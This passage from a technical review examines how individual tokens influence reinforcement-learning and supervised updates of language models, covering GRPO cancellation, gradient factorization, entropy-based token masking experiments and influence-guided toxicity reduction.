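Zhang, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *When Students Fail to Learn from Teachers*, found the same pattern in on-policy distillation, where a student model writes the rollouts and a teacher model grades every token. Each token has its own advantage, equal to the teacher's log-probability for the token minus the student's. The sign of that advantage matched the direction of the change in the token's probability only about half the time. They then varied how many tokens the update included. With a single token, the signs almost always agreed, and agreement fell as they added more. The token and its advantage stayed the same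 throughout, so the drop in agreement came from the other tokens in the update.

In an earlier experiment, Yang, Luo and colleagues (2025) found that flipping was related to the model's confidence in a token (*Do Not Let Low-Probability Tokens Over-Dominate in RL for LLMs*). Among tokens with positive advantage, those that already had a high probability were less likely to become more probable, and slightly under half of those above 0.75 did. Zhang and colleagues did not find this pattern, so it may depend on the training method.

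Because of flipping, a token's influence can't be read from its advantage. The advantage determines the sign of only one effect, the token's effect on its own log-probability. The token's observed change in probability doesn't show its influence either, because that change combines the effects of every token in the batch on this token, whereas an influence score estimates this token's effect on the target. A token's probability can therefore fall even when the token raised the target.

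### The cancellation hypothesis

In the first version of the example, "Since" appeared equally often in every rollout and most of its update cancelled. The general rule follows from the fact that a group's advantages sum to zero. Let $m_{i,u}$ measure how strongly rollout $i$'s gradient points in some direction $u$, with group average $\bar m_u$. The part of the update that survives along $u$ is

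$$S_u = \sum_i A_i\, m_{i,u} = \sum_i A_i \,(m_{i,u} - \bar m_u).$$

Features that correct and wrong rollouts share cancel out, while those more common in correct rollouts remain. Cheng and colleagues propose that this is how GRPO assigns credit to tokens even though it rewards only whole rollouts.

They support the idea with two updates from the same checkpoint and batch. Training on successful rollouts alone mostly raised the probability of template and formatting tokens, while the full GRPO update shifted the gains toward nouns, verbs and conjunctions used in reasoning. For a sample of tokens, they also estimated how much each one helped by comparing 256 continuations generated from just before it with 256 from just after it. In both successful and failed rollouts, tokens whose probability GRPO had raised helped more on average than tokens whose probability it had lowered.

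If cancellation matters, splitting a prompt's rollouts across several updates should hurt training, because the opposing terms can't cancel within a single step. Keeping each prompt's rollouts in one update raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's average benchmark accuracy from 37.8% to 42.3%, though the comparison run had collapsed during training. The gain was about one point on Qwen3-4B-Base, whose baseline was better.

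### Why identical, uncertain tokens matter most to each other

Taking inner products between full gradients for every pair of tokens requires a lot of compute, so Cheng and colleagues used only the gradient of the model's last layer. This proxy comes from *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization* (Deng, Ren and colleagues, 2025).

The last layer multiplies the hidden state $h_j$, the model's internal summary of the text so far, by a matrix $W$ to get one number per vocabulary item, and the softmax function turns these numbers into the probabilities $\pi_j$. The gradient of $\log p_j$ with respect to $W$ is $r_j h_j^\top$, where $r_j = e_{o_j} - \pi_j$ is the prediction error: a vector with a 1 at the sampled token $o_j$, minus the predicted probabilities. The inner product of two such gradients splits into two factors,

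$$\langle g_j, g_k \rangle \approx \langle h_j, h_k \rangle \,\phi_{j,k}, \qquad \phi_{j,k} = \langle r_j, r_k \rangle,$$

and multiplying out the second factor gives

$$\phi_{j,k} = \mathbf{1}[o_j = o_k] - \pi_j(o_k) - \pi_k(o_j) + \sum_v \pi_j(v)\,\pi_k(v).$$

Two tokens therefore affect each other strongly only if the model was in a similar state at both positions and made a similar error.

For two occurrences of the same token $o$, Cheng and colleagues simplify $\phi_{j,k}$ to $(1-\pi_j(o))(1-\pi_k(o))$. The product is 0.64 if the model gave the token a probability of 0.2 both times, and 0.0025 if it gave 0.95 both times. A confident prediction leaves almost no error, so updates through this layer hardly change that token's probability, and training on that token hardly changes the probabilities of others.

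The simplification omits the overlap between the alternatives to $o$, which Zhang and colleagues include in their exact formula for a token's effect on itself. The missing term is between zero and the product itself, so the true factor is between one and two times the simplified one, and the conclusion about confidence still holds.

For different tokens, $\phi_{j,k}$ is usually small, because the model rarely gives much probability to one where it sampled the other. It can be strongly negative when both tokens are likely in the same state. If the model gives "so" and "but" a probability of one half each, $\phi_{j,k}$ is +0.5 for two occurrences of "so" and −0.5 for one of each. Rollouts from the same prompt sample different tokens in the same state at the point where they first diverge, so a rule that matches only identical tokens will miss some strong negative effects.

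In the pairs that Cheng and colleagues sampled, hidden states were generally similar, and more so for identical tokens. Most values of $\phi_{j,k}$ were near zero, and the sizable ones were mainly for identical tokens. Yang and colleagues had already found by masking that uncertain tokens dominate the update. They took single plain gradient steps on ten batches of logic puzzles, once with all tokens and once with only those below 0.25 probability. The two updates changed probabilities in similar patterns. The probabilities of tokens above 0.75 even changed more when the update trained only on the uncertain tokens than when it trained only on the confident ones.

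The last layer's gradient is only a moderately accurate substitute for the full gradient. When Cheng and colleagues updated just $W$ and compared the result with a full update on the same rollouts, about 70% of tokens moved in the same direction, compared with the roughly 50% expected from guessing.

### The masked updates

The main test asks whether tokens that the factorization picks out really do move their partners. For each candidate token $c$, Cheng and colleagues chose a set of tokens $\mathcal{M}(c)$ and took the update with and without that set in the loss. With $\theta'$ for the normal result and $\theta'_{-\mathcal{M}}$ for the masked one, the masking effect is

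$$\delta(c) = \log \pi_{\theta'}(c \mid s_c) - \log \pi_{\theta'_{-\mathcal{M}}}(c \mid s_c),$$

where $s_c$ is the text before the candidate. Boost Rate is the share of candidates with $\delta(c) > 0$, meaning that the masked tokens would have raised the candidate. Mean Boost is the average of $\delta(c)$. The updates were plain gradient steps without momentum at a learning rate of 0.1, since Adam's first step would have hidden the size of each token's contribution.

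| Masked tokens | Boost Rate, output layer | Mean Boost, output layer | Boost Rate, full model | Mean Boost, full model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 50.60% | −0.0039 | 50.21% | +0.0048 |
| Same identity only | 66.20% | +0.0224 | 66.41% | +0.0241 |
| Low confidence only | 44.20% | −0.0004 | 43.04% | −0.0012 |
| Same identity and low confidence | 74.12% | +0.0301 | 75.00% | +0.0306 |

Random masks raised and lowered candidates' probabilities equally often. Masking tokens that met both conditions raised the candidate's probability three times out of four, by an average of 0.03 in log-probability, which would move a token from a probability of 0.200 to about 0.206. Masking tokens with low confidence but without matching identity had no useful effect, as the factorization predicts. Boost Rate rose steadily with the coupling strength the proxy assigned, and masking more of the most strongly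 coupled tokens increased both measures.

The output-layer and full-model columns agree closely, even though the two kinds of update move nearly a third of tokens in opposite directions. The proxy seems good enough to select a group of influential tokens, but using it to rank single tokens would be much riskier.

Cheng and colleagues do not report how many candidates they tested or how many tokens they masked for each. With 100 independent candidates, the standard error of a Boost Rate near 50% would be 5 points, so 75% would be far outside chance but 43% would not. They also do not report the masked tokens' advantages. Identical tokens have positive inner products, so whether one token raises or lowers the other depends on the sign of the first token's advantage. If positive and negative advantages had balanced, the Boost Rate would have stayed near 50% however strong the coupling was. A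 rate of 75% means that positive advantages usually outweighed negative ones. The experiment confirms that the selected tokens have real effects with a consistent direction, but Boost Rate does not compare each candidate's predicted effect with its measured effect.

### Single tokens and whole answers

Zhang and colleagues made that comparison by removing one token at a time from a plain gradient step and measuring the change in the log-probabilities of other tokens. For the strongest 20% of predicted effects, predictions and measurements had a correlation of 0.941 and a slope of 0.987, where a slope of 1 would mean that the predicted sizes were right on average. The signs agreed in 92.4% of cases. The prediction error also shrank with the square of the learning rate, as it should for a first-order approximation. Halving the learning rate halves the effect and quarters the error.

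This is the most direct evidence that a token influence score, computed with full gradients, measures what it is meant to within one step. The formula is the same as for GRPO, but the advantages come from a different source. The weaker 80% of effects were too small to test at the numerical precision of the model's forward pass, and GRPO may leave even more of them too small to test. In one of the distillation batches, a single end-of-text token with an advantage of −22.5 accounted for 32% of all influence between the 200 positions examined. In a GRPO group of eight with right-or-wrong rewards, no advantage can exceed 2.65 in size.

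Deng, Ren and colleagues tested a larger target, the average log-likelihood of all correct responses to a question. For each question they reset the model, took one GRPO update on eight rollouts, and measured the change. On some questions the correct responses became barely more likely, or even less likely. Setting the negative advantages to zero usually produced much larger gains, which suggests that training on the wrong responses was the cause.

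They then used the output-layer formula to score each token of a wrong response by how much penalizing it would hurt the correct ones, and masked tokens above a threshold by setting their advantage to zero. Many of these tokens belonged to correct steps inside wrong solutions. Masking the high-scoring tokens improved the likelihood of correct responses across the questions tested on three small models, while masking equally many random tokens from the wrong responses helped only modestly. This control is important because removing any part of the penalty could have helped. The summed scores also helped identify the questions with the smallest gains. They picked out five of the bottom ten among 57 candidates for one model and six of the bottom ten among 47 for another, compared with about two expected by chance.

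### From one update to a trained model

These results support first-order scores for a plain gradient step, measured on text from the same batch. But researchers usually want to explain a model trained for hundreds of steps, most often with AdamW.

Plain gradient descent is a realistic option in this setting. Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Need Adam?*, trained language models with GRPO and found that plain gradient descent performed about as well as AdamW. On mathematics benchmarks, Qwen3-8B averaged 70.0% with plain gradient descent and 69.5% with AdamW. But AdamW changed about 9% of the parameters and plain gradient descent about 0.01%, so a token's effect under one optimizer is weak evidence of its effect under the other.

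Momentum, AdamW's running average of past gradients, also spreads a token's contribution over time. With the usual setting, a gradient enters the average with a weight of 10% at its own step, 9% at the next, 8.1% at the one after, and so on. Masking a token for one AdamW step in the middle of a run and measuring immediately would therefore capture only about a tenth of what the token contributes through momentum. The rest of the average can't be used to estimate the missing part, because Mukherjee and colleagues found that the current gradient was almost perpendicular to the accumulated momentum (a cosine similarity of −0.007, compared with 0.997 in supervised fine-tuning).

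A token's effect can also change when a run reuses its rollouts. At the first update after sampling, token probabilities haven't changed yet, so GRPO clips nothing. *What are Key Factors for Updates in RL for LLM Reasoning?* (2026) shows that the probability ratios of uncertain tokens spread out fastest as updates accumulate, with a variance roughly proportional to $(1-\pi)^2$, where $\pi$ is the token's probability, so clipping removes these tokens most often. Uncertain tokens therefore dominate the gradient at first, and confident ones take over once the model has drifted far enough from the policy that generated the rollouts. The paper uses this reversal to reconcile two earlier studies that favored opposite kinds of tokens, one with 2 updates per batch of rollouts and the other with 16. A token ranking measured at the first update may therefore be wrong for later updates on the same rollouts.

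When Cheng and colleagues applied GRPO repeatedly to one fixed batch, the difference in estimated value between raised and lowered tokens kept growing. This is limited evidence that the average pattern persists over repeated steps on the same data. But a real run moves on to new batches, where the same tokens appear with different advantages, and masking tokens in a single update cannot measure how those batches change the effect of an earlier update.

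The targets are also narrow. Cheng and colleagues measured effects on tokens from the same batch, and Deng, Ren and colleagues measured effects on answers to the same question. In both cases, many identical words appear in similar contexts. A behavior such as refusing requests shows up on prompts that share far less text with the batch, so each token's effect on it is probably much weaker. Measuring the behavior directly after one update is also impractical. If a model refuses 20% of the time and a mask changes this by a tenth of a percentage point, separating the two models by two standard errors takes about 1.3 million sampled responses from each. A one-step test has to use a smoother target, such as the log-probability of a typical refusal, and its result applies to the behavior only if the target and the behavior rise and fall together.

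## Masking whole classes of tokens for a full training run

Masking tokens for a full training run captures effects through later batches, which a single update leaves out. If the model samples its own rollouts, it also captures the mask's effect on what the model writes. Several groups have trained language models this way, usually to find a better training method. At every step, they zero the loss terms for a whole class of tokens, chosen by a simple property such as the model's uncertainty or the token's position. None of these groups chose tokens by influence score, so their results neither confirm nor refute such scores. But the results do show the effects of masking large classes of tokens and how easily final accuracy can mislead about influence.

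### Training on the most uncertain fifth

In *Beyond the 80/20 Rule*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025) sorted tokens by entropy, a measure of how uncertain the model was when it chose the token. At position $t$ it is

$$H_t = -\sum_v \pi_t(v) \log \pi_t(v),$$

where $\pi_t(v)$ is the probability of vocabulary item $v$. Entropy is near zero when one candidate has almost all the probability, and about 0.69 when two candidates are equally likely. Of a million tokens that Qwen3-8B wrote on competition problems, about half had an entropy below 0.01 and only a fifth were above 0.672. The most uncertain tokens were often words that set the direction of the next step, such as "wait", "however" and "suppose". The most certain ones were mainly word endings and pieces of code or formulas.

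They trained with DAPO, a variant of GRPO that has no reference-model penalty and skips groups whose responses are all correct or all wrong. In each batch they kept the loss terms of the 20% of tokens with the highest entropy and zeroed the rest, but still divided the summed loss by the total number of tokens. The table gives average percent accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks.

| Model | All tokens | Top 20% by entropy | Effect of masking the other 80% |
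|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 53.7 | 54.2 | −0.5 |
| Qwen3-14B | 61.4 | 64.4 | −3.0 |
| Qwen3-32B | 66.6 | 70.7 | −4.1 |

A negative masking effect means that the model did worse when it trained on those tokens than when it didn't. On the 8B model, the reverse mask, which kept only the 80% of tokens with the lowest entropy, did much worse than normal training. Keeping the 10% or 50% with the highest entropy, instead of 20%, made little difference on that model. On the two larger models, keeping 10% was slightly worse than keeping 20%, and training on all tokens was clearly worse. Wang and colleagues concluded that high-entropy tokens account for nearly all the gains from reinforcement learning, and that the others contribute little or hinder learning.

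Some of the improvement may have come from longer rollouts, since longer reasoning can help on hard problems. The masked 32B model's responses averaged about 7,200 tokens, compared with 5,800 after normal training. A one-step influence score doesn't include this effect. The main comparisons also lack a random mask, so they don't show whether any other fifth of the tokens would have done as well.

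### Confident tokens still teach

Later results were less consistent. In *Which Tokens Matter?*, Lv, Zheng and colleagues (2026) applied the same entropy mask to GRPO on three Qwen2.5 models. Average accuracy on competition problems fell from 12.15% to 11.64% for the 1.5B model and from 18.53% to 17.86% for the 3B model, but rose from 29.05% to 29.88% for the 7B model. They used a single random seed, so changes this small may be noise. Their own method keeps tokens whose surprise falls within an interval. On the 7B model, setting the upper limit to 0.8, 0.9 and 0.95 gave accuracies of 31.24%, 29.13% and 30.11%. There is no obvious reason for the middle setting to be the worst, so two runs may differ by a point or more by chance.

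They also tried keeping only tokens with probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9, or in one of two narrower ranges. Accuracy fell in all nine runs, by 0.7 to 4.9 points. A decline this consistent is harder to attribute to chance. These masks remove very unlikely tokens as well as confident ones, so the runs don't show which of the two kinds was needed for training.

In *Where Hindsight Credit Can Reside*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on one class of tokens at a time. They defined four classes by whether the rollout succeeded or failed and whether the token's entropy was above the group's average (uncertain) or below it (confident). Among successful rollouts, training on confident tokens eventually gave the same average accuracy on the AIME 2024 competition problems as training on uncertain tokens, but took 5.5 times as many steps. It also made the model's answers less varied,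 so the model was less likely to solve a problem at least once in 32 attempts. Among failed rollouts, training on uncertain tokens was also faster, by a factor of about 1.5.

When a run trains on only successful or only failed rollouts, updates from the two classes also can't offset each other. Each class therefore pushed the model in directions that the full update would have largely cancelled, so the result of training on it alone is a poor guide to its influence in an ordinary run.

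### Uncertain tokens have large gradients

Confident and uncertain tokens differ partly in the size of their gradients. Lv, Zhang and Zhang (2026) found in *GMTS* that, within a response, the size of a token's gradient rises roughly in proportion to its entropy. They also proved a limiting version of this relation for the gradient at the model's output, as the probability of the sampled token approaches 1.

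Masking most of the tokens can remove little of the gradient. Suppose a response has 100 tokens, each chosen from two candidates, and the model gave 80 of them a probability of 0.99 and the other 20 a probability of 0.5. For a token with probability $p$, the gradient of the log-probability with respect to the model's output scores has length $\sqrt{2}\,(1-p)$, which is 0.014 for a confident token and 0.71 for an uncertain one. Masking the 80 confident tokens therefore removes only about 7% of the summed gradient length, so a very small change in accuracy would be unsurprising.

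The relation between entropy and gradient size does not hold across responses, because the advantage scales every gradient in a rollout. Lv, Zhang and Zhang therefore ranked tokens by entropy multiplied by the effective advantage, which accounts for clipping. Keeping the top 20% of tokens by this measure beat the plain entropy mask by about 1 to 3 points on mathematics benchmarks. The measure ignores the gradient's direction, so it can rank a token highly even if its gradient is perpendicular to the target's and therefore has no first-order influence on the target.

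Gradient size also complicates the reverse mask, which trains only on confident tokens. These tokens contribute only a small part of the update in the original run. When they are the only tokens trained on, they set the direction of the whole update, and AdamW still takes steps of nearly normal length. The poor result of such a run therefore shows the effect of confident tokens when the optimizer amplifies their gradients. Their effect could have been quite different in the original run, where other tokens contributed larger gradients.

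### Random tokens do nearly as well

In *Not All Tokens Learn Alike*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B-Base with DAPO on a random 20% of response tokens as a control. The model reached 42.60% accuracy, compared with 43.55% when trained on all tokens. The gap was slightly larger when averaged over the last five checkpoints (41.56% compared with 43.09%).

Their explanation is that a random subset estimates the same average gradient. Let $T$ be the number of tokens, $\bar g$ their mean gradient, $\bar V$ the mean squared length of a single token's gradient, and $p$ the probability of keeping a token. The expected cosine between the subset's gradient and the full gradient is approximately

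$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1 + \dfrac{1-p}{p}\cdot\dfrac{\bar V}{T\,\lVert \bar g\rVert^2}}}.$$

If all the token gradients had equal length and were perpendicular, $\lVert \bar g\rVert^2$ would equal $\bar V/T$ and the cosine would be $\sqrt{p}$, or 0.45 for a fifth of the tokens. If 100,000 tokens instead have enough direction in common that $\lVert \bar g\rVert^2$ is a thousandth of $\bar V$, the cosine rises to 0.98. In the runs, random subsets stayed closer to the full gradient than the other measured subsets, and their alignment varied least. Li and colleagues divided by the number of kept tokens, which in a large batch is close to the Horvitz–Thompson reweighting that Sang and colleagues used.

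A second set of runs used more training data and full benchmarks to compare the random mask with an entropy mask of the same size. The averages are reported with the standard deviation over repeated runs.

| Tokens trained on | AIME | OlympiadBench | Minerva | MATH | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 5.83 | 34.24 | 25.69 | 71.80 | 34.39 ± 0.47 |
| Top 20% by entropy | 1.84 | 33.67 | 27.47 | 74.41 | 34.35 ± 1.14 |
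| Random 20% | 8.12 | 32.83 | 22.94 | 70.91 | 33.70 ± 0.71 |

Training on the most uncertain tokens scored 0.65 points higher than training on random ones, which is less than the spread between repeated runs. So for a model of this size, the fact that training on a fifth of the tokens is enough doesn't show that uncertain tokens matter more than others. It is still unclear why the mask helped the 14B and 32B models in the earlier experiment, since those runs had no random control.

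The averages are also equal partly because differences between benchmarks nearly cancel. Masking the less uncertain 80% of tokens raised the AIME score by 4.0 points but lowered Minerva by 1.8 and MATH by 2.6. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so four points is little more than one problem. Still, a class of tokens can affect abilities in opposite directions and appear to have no effect on the average, so a test of influence needs a specific target.

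### Why a good score does not rule out influence

In a plain gradient step, a random 80% of the tokens contributes on average 80% of the total influence on any target. Those tokens influenced the original run, but training without them lowered accuracy by only about one point. The model learned much the same things from the remaining tokens. The tokens are redundant in the sense that the model can learn the same thing from any of several, so removing some of them changes little.

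Whether two classes of tokens look redundant depends partly on whether their effects are measured in the behavior's rate or in its log-odds. Suppose a behavior starts at a rate of 12%, which is −2 in log-odds, and two classes each raise its log-odds by 4 over the run. Normal training brings the rate to 99.8%. Masking either class alone leaves it at 88%, an effect of about 12 percentage points. Masking both leaves it at 12%, an effect of about 88 points, nearly four times the sum of the separate effects. The separate effects look small because either class alone is enough to bring the rate close to its ceiling. In log-odds, which have no ceiling, the effects are 4, 4 and 8, so they add up.

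The training process also creates redundancy. Dividing the loss by the number of kept tokens, or using AdamW, makes the remaining tokens' updates larger, which makes up for some of what the mask removed. Fresh rollouts also compensate, because a masked model that learns more slowly can keep learning from problems that the normally trained model has already mastered.

One way to detect redundancy is to mask more and more tokens until the remaining ones can no longer make up for those masked. *TIP* (2026) did this for on-policy distillation. Keeping half of the tokens, chosen by entropy, matched or beat full training on most benchmarks, and one Llama model improved from 71.0% to 74.0% on MATH. Keeping fewer often gave lower accuracy than full training, which suggests that some of the discarded low-entropy tokens were useful. Redundancy also lowers the correlation between summed influence scores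 and measured effects across random masks.

### Why a collapse does not prove influence

Li and colleagues were mainly interested in a different property, attention entropy. It measures how widely the model spreads its attention over earlier tokens when it produces a new one. If $a_{t,j}$ is the share of attention that position $t$ gives to position $j$, and $N_t$ is the number of visible positions, the normalized attention entropy is

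$$-\frac{1}{\log N_t} \sum_j a_{t,j} \log a_{t,j}.$$

It has little to do with uncertainty about the next token. Across about 98,000 tokens, the correlation between the two entropies was −0.19.

Training on the fifth of tokens with the lowest attention entropy was stable and averaged 31.72%. Training on the fifth with the highest attention entropy collapsed in 5 of 8 runs, and the first signs appeared at about step 22. In the collapsed runs, responses became very short, their length fluctuated widely, or the reasoning degenerated. The three runs that didn't collapse averaged 35.80%, slightly above normal training, and scored 12.31% on AIME compared with 5.83%.

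The eight runs averaged 22.10%, which implies about 14% for the five that collapsed. The effect of masking the other tokens was therefore about +20 points in five runs and −1.4 in three, although every run used the same masking rule. The average effect of +12 points is not close to the effect in either group. If the drop in accuracy measured how much the model needed the masked tokens, the three runs that did not collapse could not have done so well without them.

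The mask may have changed the probability of a collapse, but estimating that takes many runs. Five of the eight masked runs collapsed, and none of the three comparable runs on all tokens did. If the mask made no difference and five of these eleven runs were going to collapse anyway, all five would be masked runs about 12% of the time. Large spikes in the gradient make a real link between masking and collapse likely, but they don't establish how strong it is.

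The harm came from training only on the tokens with high attention entropy, not from the tokens themselves. When Li and colleagues gave these tokens extra weight throughout training but kept all the others, accuracy averaged 35.76%. Fresh rollouts can make a small problem worse, because a model that starts writing short or confused responses trains on them in the next round.

### Position, gradient size and the denominator

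Classes of tokens differ in several ways at once, so Li and colleagues also trained on subsets chosen by simpler properties, such as position. When trained on only the first fifth of each response, the model learned almost nothing, and its responses soon became very short. This mask always excluded the last token, so the model never trained directly on the decision to stop. The shortening must have been a side effect of training on earlier tokens. Training on only the last fifth worked better, but performance stayed well below that of normal training and often got worse late in the run. Neither position mask gave results like those of the attention-entropy masks, which is evidence that the attention-entropy masks were not just selecting a part of the response.

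Training on the fifth of tokens with the lowest prediction entropy left accuracy near zero on most measures, and response length eventually collapsed. The model learned gradually when trained on the fifth with the largest loss terms, but not when trained on the fifth with the smallest. Matching masks on loss size doesn't control for gradient size, because at the first update after sampling, all the tokens in a rollout have the same advantage and a probability ratio of 1, so their loss terms are equal even if their gradients differ greatly.

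They also tested dividing the loss by the number of kept tokens instead of all tokens, which makes the gradient five times as large because only a fifth of the tokens are kept. Training on tokens with low attention entropy was stable with either denominator. When trained on tokens with high attention entropy, the model learned little with the all-token denominator, and its responses often shrank. With the kept-token denominator, the gradient spiked and response lengths were erratic. The choice of denominator therefore doesn't explain the contrast between the two classes. AdamW should cancel most of a constant factor of five, so the different kinds of failure may come from gradient clipping, which limits large gradients before AdamW uses them, or from chance.

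The gradients themselves offer a more direct comparison. The update from tokens with low attention entropy had a cosine of about 0.7 with the full update early in training, and then drifted away from it. The update from tokens with high attention entropy was often large, but it aligned poorly in the middle of the run. Li and colleagues also computed how far each subset's gradient $g_S$ points along the full gradient $g$:

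$$\frac{\langle g_S, g\rangle}{\lVert g\rVert^2}.$$

If the target is the batch's own training objective, with gradient $g$, and both gradients use the all-token denominator, this ratio is the sum of the subset's influence scores divided by the sum over the whole batch. With tokens split into ten groups by attention entropy, the higher-entropy groups often had large shares of the influence early and in the middle of training, but the lower-entropy groups had substantial shares too. These shares kept changing throughout the run.

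### A chosen mask with random and inverted controls

*GRIT* (Cho, Bae and colleagues, 2026) compared a chosen mask with two controls, using the same training method, on vision-language models, which answer questions about images. These models sometimes misread part of an image but still reach the right answer, and the reward then reinforces the misreading. In a sample of correct responses to questions that required reasoning about text-heavy images, 35% contained such an error.

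They used the model's attention to find likely misreadings. In each correct response, they took the half of the tokens with the least attention to the image, then masked the half of those whose attention was most spread out. They did not mask punctuation, mathematical operators or formatting tags, so the mask covered at most about a quarter of the tokens in correct responses. They masked nothing in wrong responses. The table shows accuracy for Qwen2.5-VL-7B on two benchmarks, in percent.

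| Training | OCR-Reasoning | GRIT-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20.58 | 66.0 |
| DAPO, no mask | 19.55 | 64.7 |
| DAPO, chosen mask | 24.04 | 74.9 |
| DAPO, random mask | 19.46 | 62.4 |
| DAPO, inverted mask | 17.49 | 59.0 |

Masking the chosen tokens raised the GRIT-Bench score by 10.2 points, so training on them seems to have done considerable harm. Masking random tokens lowered the score by 2.3 points, so the choice of tokens mattered. GRIT-Bench has 2,855 questions, and the standard error of a difference between two models from the choice of questions alone is about 1.3 points. The 12.5-point gap between the two masks is far larger than that, but the 2.3-point drop could be chance. Each mask has only one reported score, so the variation between training runs is unknown.

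The mask covered tokens with weak attention to the image only in correct responses. These tokens also occur in wrong responses, where their advantage is negative. Normally, the rewards in correct responses offset some of those penalties. With the mask, only the penalties remain, so training may actively discourage these tokens. The experiment therefore doesn't show what would happen if training ignored them everywhere.

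### Controls for a masked run

A random mask needs to remove the same number of tokens as the chosen mask, from the same set of rollouts. Comparing the two then separates the effect of choosing those tokens from the effect of training on fewer tokens with a noisier gradient. The rollouts need to match because if the chosen mask covers only correct responses, a random mask spread over all responses would change the balance between rewards and penalties differently.

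The inverted mask keeps the chosen tokens and removes the others. It usually differs in size from the chosen mask. In GRIT, it removed at least three times as many tokens. Some of the drop in accuracy may therefore come from the mask's size, so it needs its own random control. The inverted mask is particularly useful for testing whether the effects of the two groups of tokens add up. If they do, and the two masks together cover every token, the gains from the two masked runs, both measured from the untrained model, should sum to the gain from normal training.

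GRIT masks tokens only in correct responses, so the wrong responses contribute to both masked runs. If effects add up, the sum of the two masked runs' gains should exceed the gain from normal training by the contribution of the wrong responses. On GRIT-Bench, the masked runs changed accuracy by +8.9 and −7.0 points, a total of +1.9, while normal training changed it by −1.3. The wrong responses would then have contributed +3.2 points. A run that masked every token in the correct responses could check this, because it should score about 69.2% if effects add up. A very different score would mean that the classes interact, or that runs vary too much for the comparison to work.

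A matched random mask controls for other properties that tokens in the class share. The researcher sorts tokens into bins by position and gradient size, then replaces the chosen tokens in each bin with an equal number of other tokens from the same bin. Li and colleagues describe random masks matched on position and token type. Matching on gradient size is harder for an entropy mask, because few low-entropy tokens have gradients as large as those of high-entropy tokens. The exceptions are mostly cases in which the model gave one token high probability but sampled another. When the two groups share few bins, the experiment cannot separate the effect of entropy from the effect of gradient size.

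Each of these masks needs several seeds, and collapsed runs have to be included in the results. Dropping the five collapsed runs would have raised the average from 22.10% to 35.80%. A run in Li and colleagues' main comparison took about 576 GPU-hours, so testing a chosen mask, a random mask, an inverted mask and normal training with five seeds each would take about 11,500 GPU-hours.

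## Retraining on token scores in supervised language models

The closest tests of token influence scores come from supervised training, in which a model learns to predict existing text. In the notation used so far, supervised training gives every token an advantage of +1. The score therefore has the same form as in reinforcement learning, token scores still sum to the whole document's score, and a token mask works the same way.

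The supervised results carry over to reinforcement learning less well than the formulas do. A supervised run uses a fixed dataset, often for several passes, so masking a token can't change the text the model trains on later, whereas in reinforcement learning it can change later rollouts. Supervised training also only raises the probability of the tokens it trains on, so masking never removes an update that lowers a token's probability, whereas masking a token in a failed rollout does.

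### How IF-Guide chooses tokens

In *IF-GUIDE*, Coalson, Bae and colleagues (2025) used influence scores to make language models less toxic. They first scored whole documents, using influence functions to estimate how much each one had raised the probability of toxic completions in Pythia-160M, a 160-million-parameter model they had trained on a billion tokens of web text. They then removed the highest-scoring documents and retrained the model from scratch. Removing up to 10% of the documents cut toxicity by at most 10%. Removing half cut it by a third, but raised perplexity, a measure of how badly the model predicts ordinary text, by 21%.

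High-scoring documents often contained common tokens, such as punctuation and "the", that have nothing to do with toxicity. The revised method therefore scores each token against two sets of examples. If $g_{i,j}$ is the gradient of the log-probability of token $j$ in document $i$, its score is

$$S_{ij} = (\bar g_{\text{tox}} - \bar g_{\text{safe}})^\top H^{-1} g_{i,j}.$$

Here $\bar g_{\text{tox}}$ and $\bar g_{\text{safe}}$ are the average gradients of the log-probabilities of toxic and harmless completions. The target is therefore the log-probability of toxic completions minus that of harmless ones, and the subtraction cancels what the two kinds of text have in common. $H$ is the curvature of the training loss, which Coalson and colleagues approximate with EK-FAC.

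Penalizing the top-scoring tokens directly worked poorly, so they added a selection procedure. They mark every token with a score above the 99th percentile, then rank documents by the harmonic mean of two normalized quantities, the number of marked tokens and the sum of those tokens' scores. This favors documents with many marked tokens over documents with one outlier. They go down the ranking, selecting each marked token and one neighbor on either side, until they have 2% of the training data. The threshold marks 10 million of the billion tokens and the final selection contains 20 million, so at least half of the selected tokens are neighbors below the threshold.

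### Penalizing and masking

The selected tokens, $T_i$ in document $i$, enter the loss with the opposite sign:

$$-\sum_{j \notin T_i} \log p_{i,j} + \lambda \sum_{j \in T_i} \log p_{i,j},$$

where $p_{i,j}$ is the model's probability for the token. This changes a selected token's advantage from +1 to $-\lambda$. Setting $\lambda = 0$ gives an ordinary token mask, and Coalson and colleagues use $\lambda = 1$.

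With the penalty, Pythia-160M's expected maximum toxicity fell from 0.557 to 0.101. To compute this measure, Coalson and colleagues sampled 25 completions of each prompt, took the highest toxicity score a classifier gave any of them, and averaged these scores over the prompts. On Pythia-410M, they also compared the penalty with masking the same tokens and with penalizing text chosen in other ways.

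| Training | Expected maximum toxicity | Prompts with a toxic completion | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.571 | 57.5% | 20.80 |
| Selected tokens masked | 0.301 | 26.3% | 20.78 |
| Selected tokens penalized | 0.135 | 8.5% | 21.88 |
| Top tokens by plain influence, penalized | 0.445 | 43.4% | 21.04 |
| Text chosen by a toxicity classifier, penalized | 0.272 | 21.1% | 88.43 |

Masking alone removed nearly half of the toxicity and left perplexity unchanged. Masking 2% of the tokens worked far better here than removing 10% of the documents had on the smaller model, which suggests that much of the problem in that first attempt was the choice of what to remove. Coalson and colleagues had concluded from its failure that filtering is not enough and that a penalty is necessary.

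The table also allows a rough check of the first-order theory. A penalty removes the selected tokens' push and adds one of size $\lambda$ in the opposite direction, so its predicted effect is $1 + \lambda$ times that of a mask, or twice as large when $\lambda = 1$. In log-odds, the share of prompts with a toxic completion was +0.30 after normal training, −1.03 with the mask and −2.38 with the penalty. The effects are therefore 1.33 and 2.68, a ratio of almost exactly 2. Expected maximum toxicity, which can't fall below zero, gives a ratio of only 1.6. The close agreement in log-odds may be a coincidence, since each figure comes from one run with AdamW over four passes through the data. The prediction fails for stronger penalties. When $\lambda$ was above 1, the models repeated tokens endlessly and their measured toxicity rose above 0.80.

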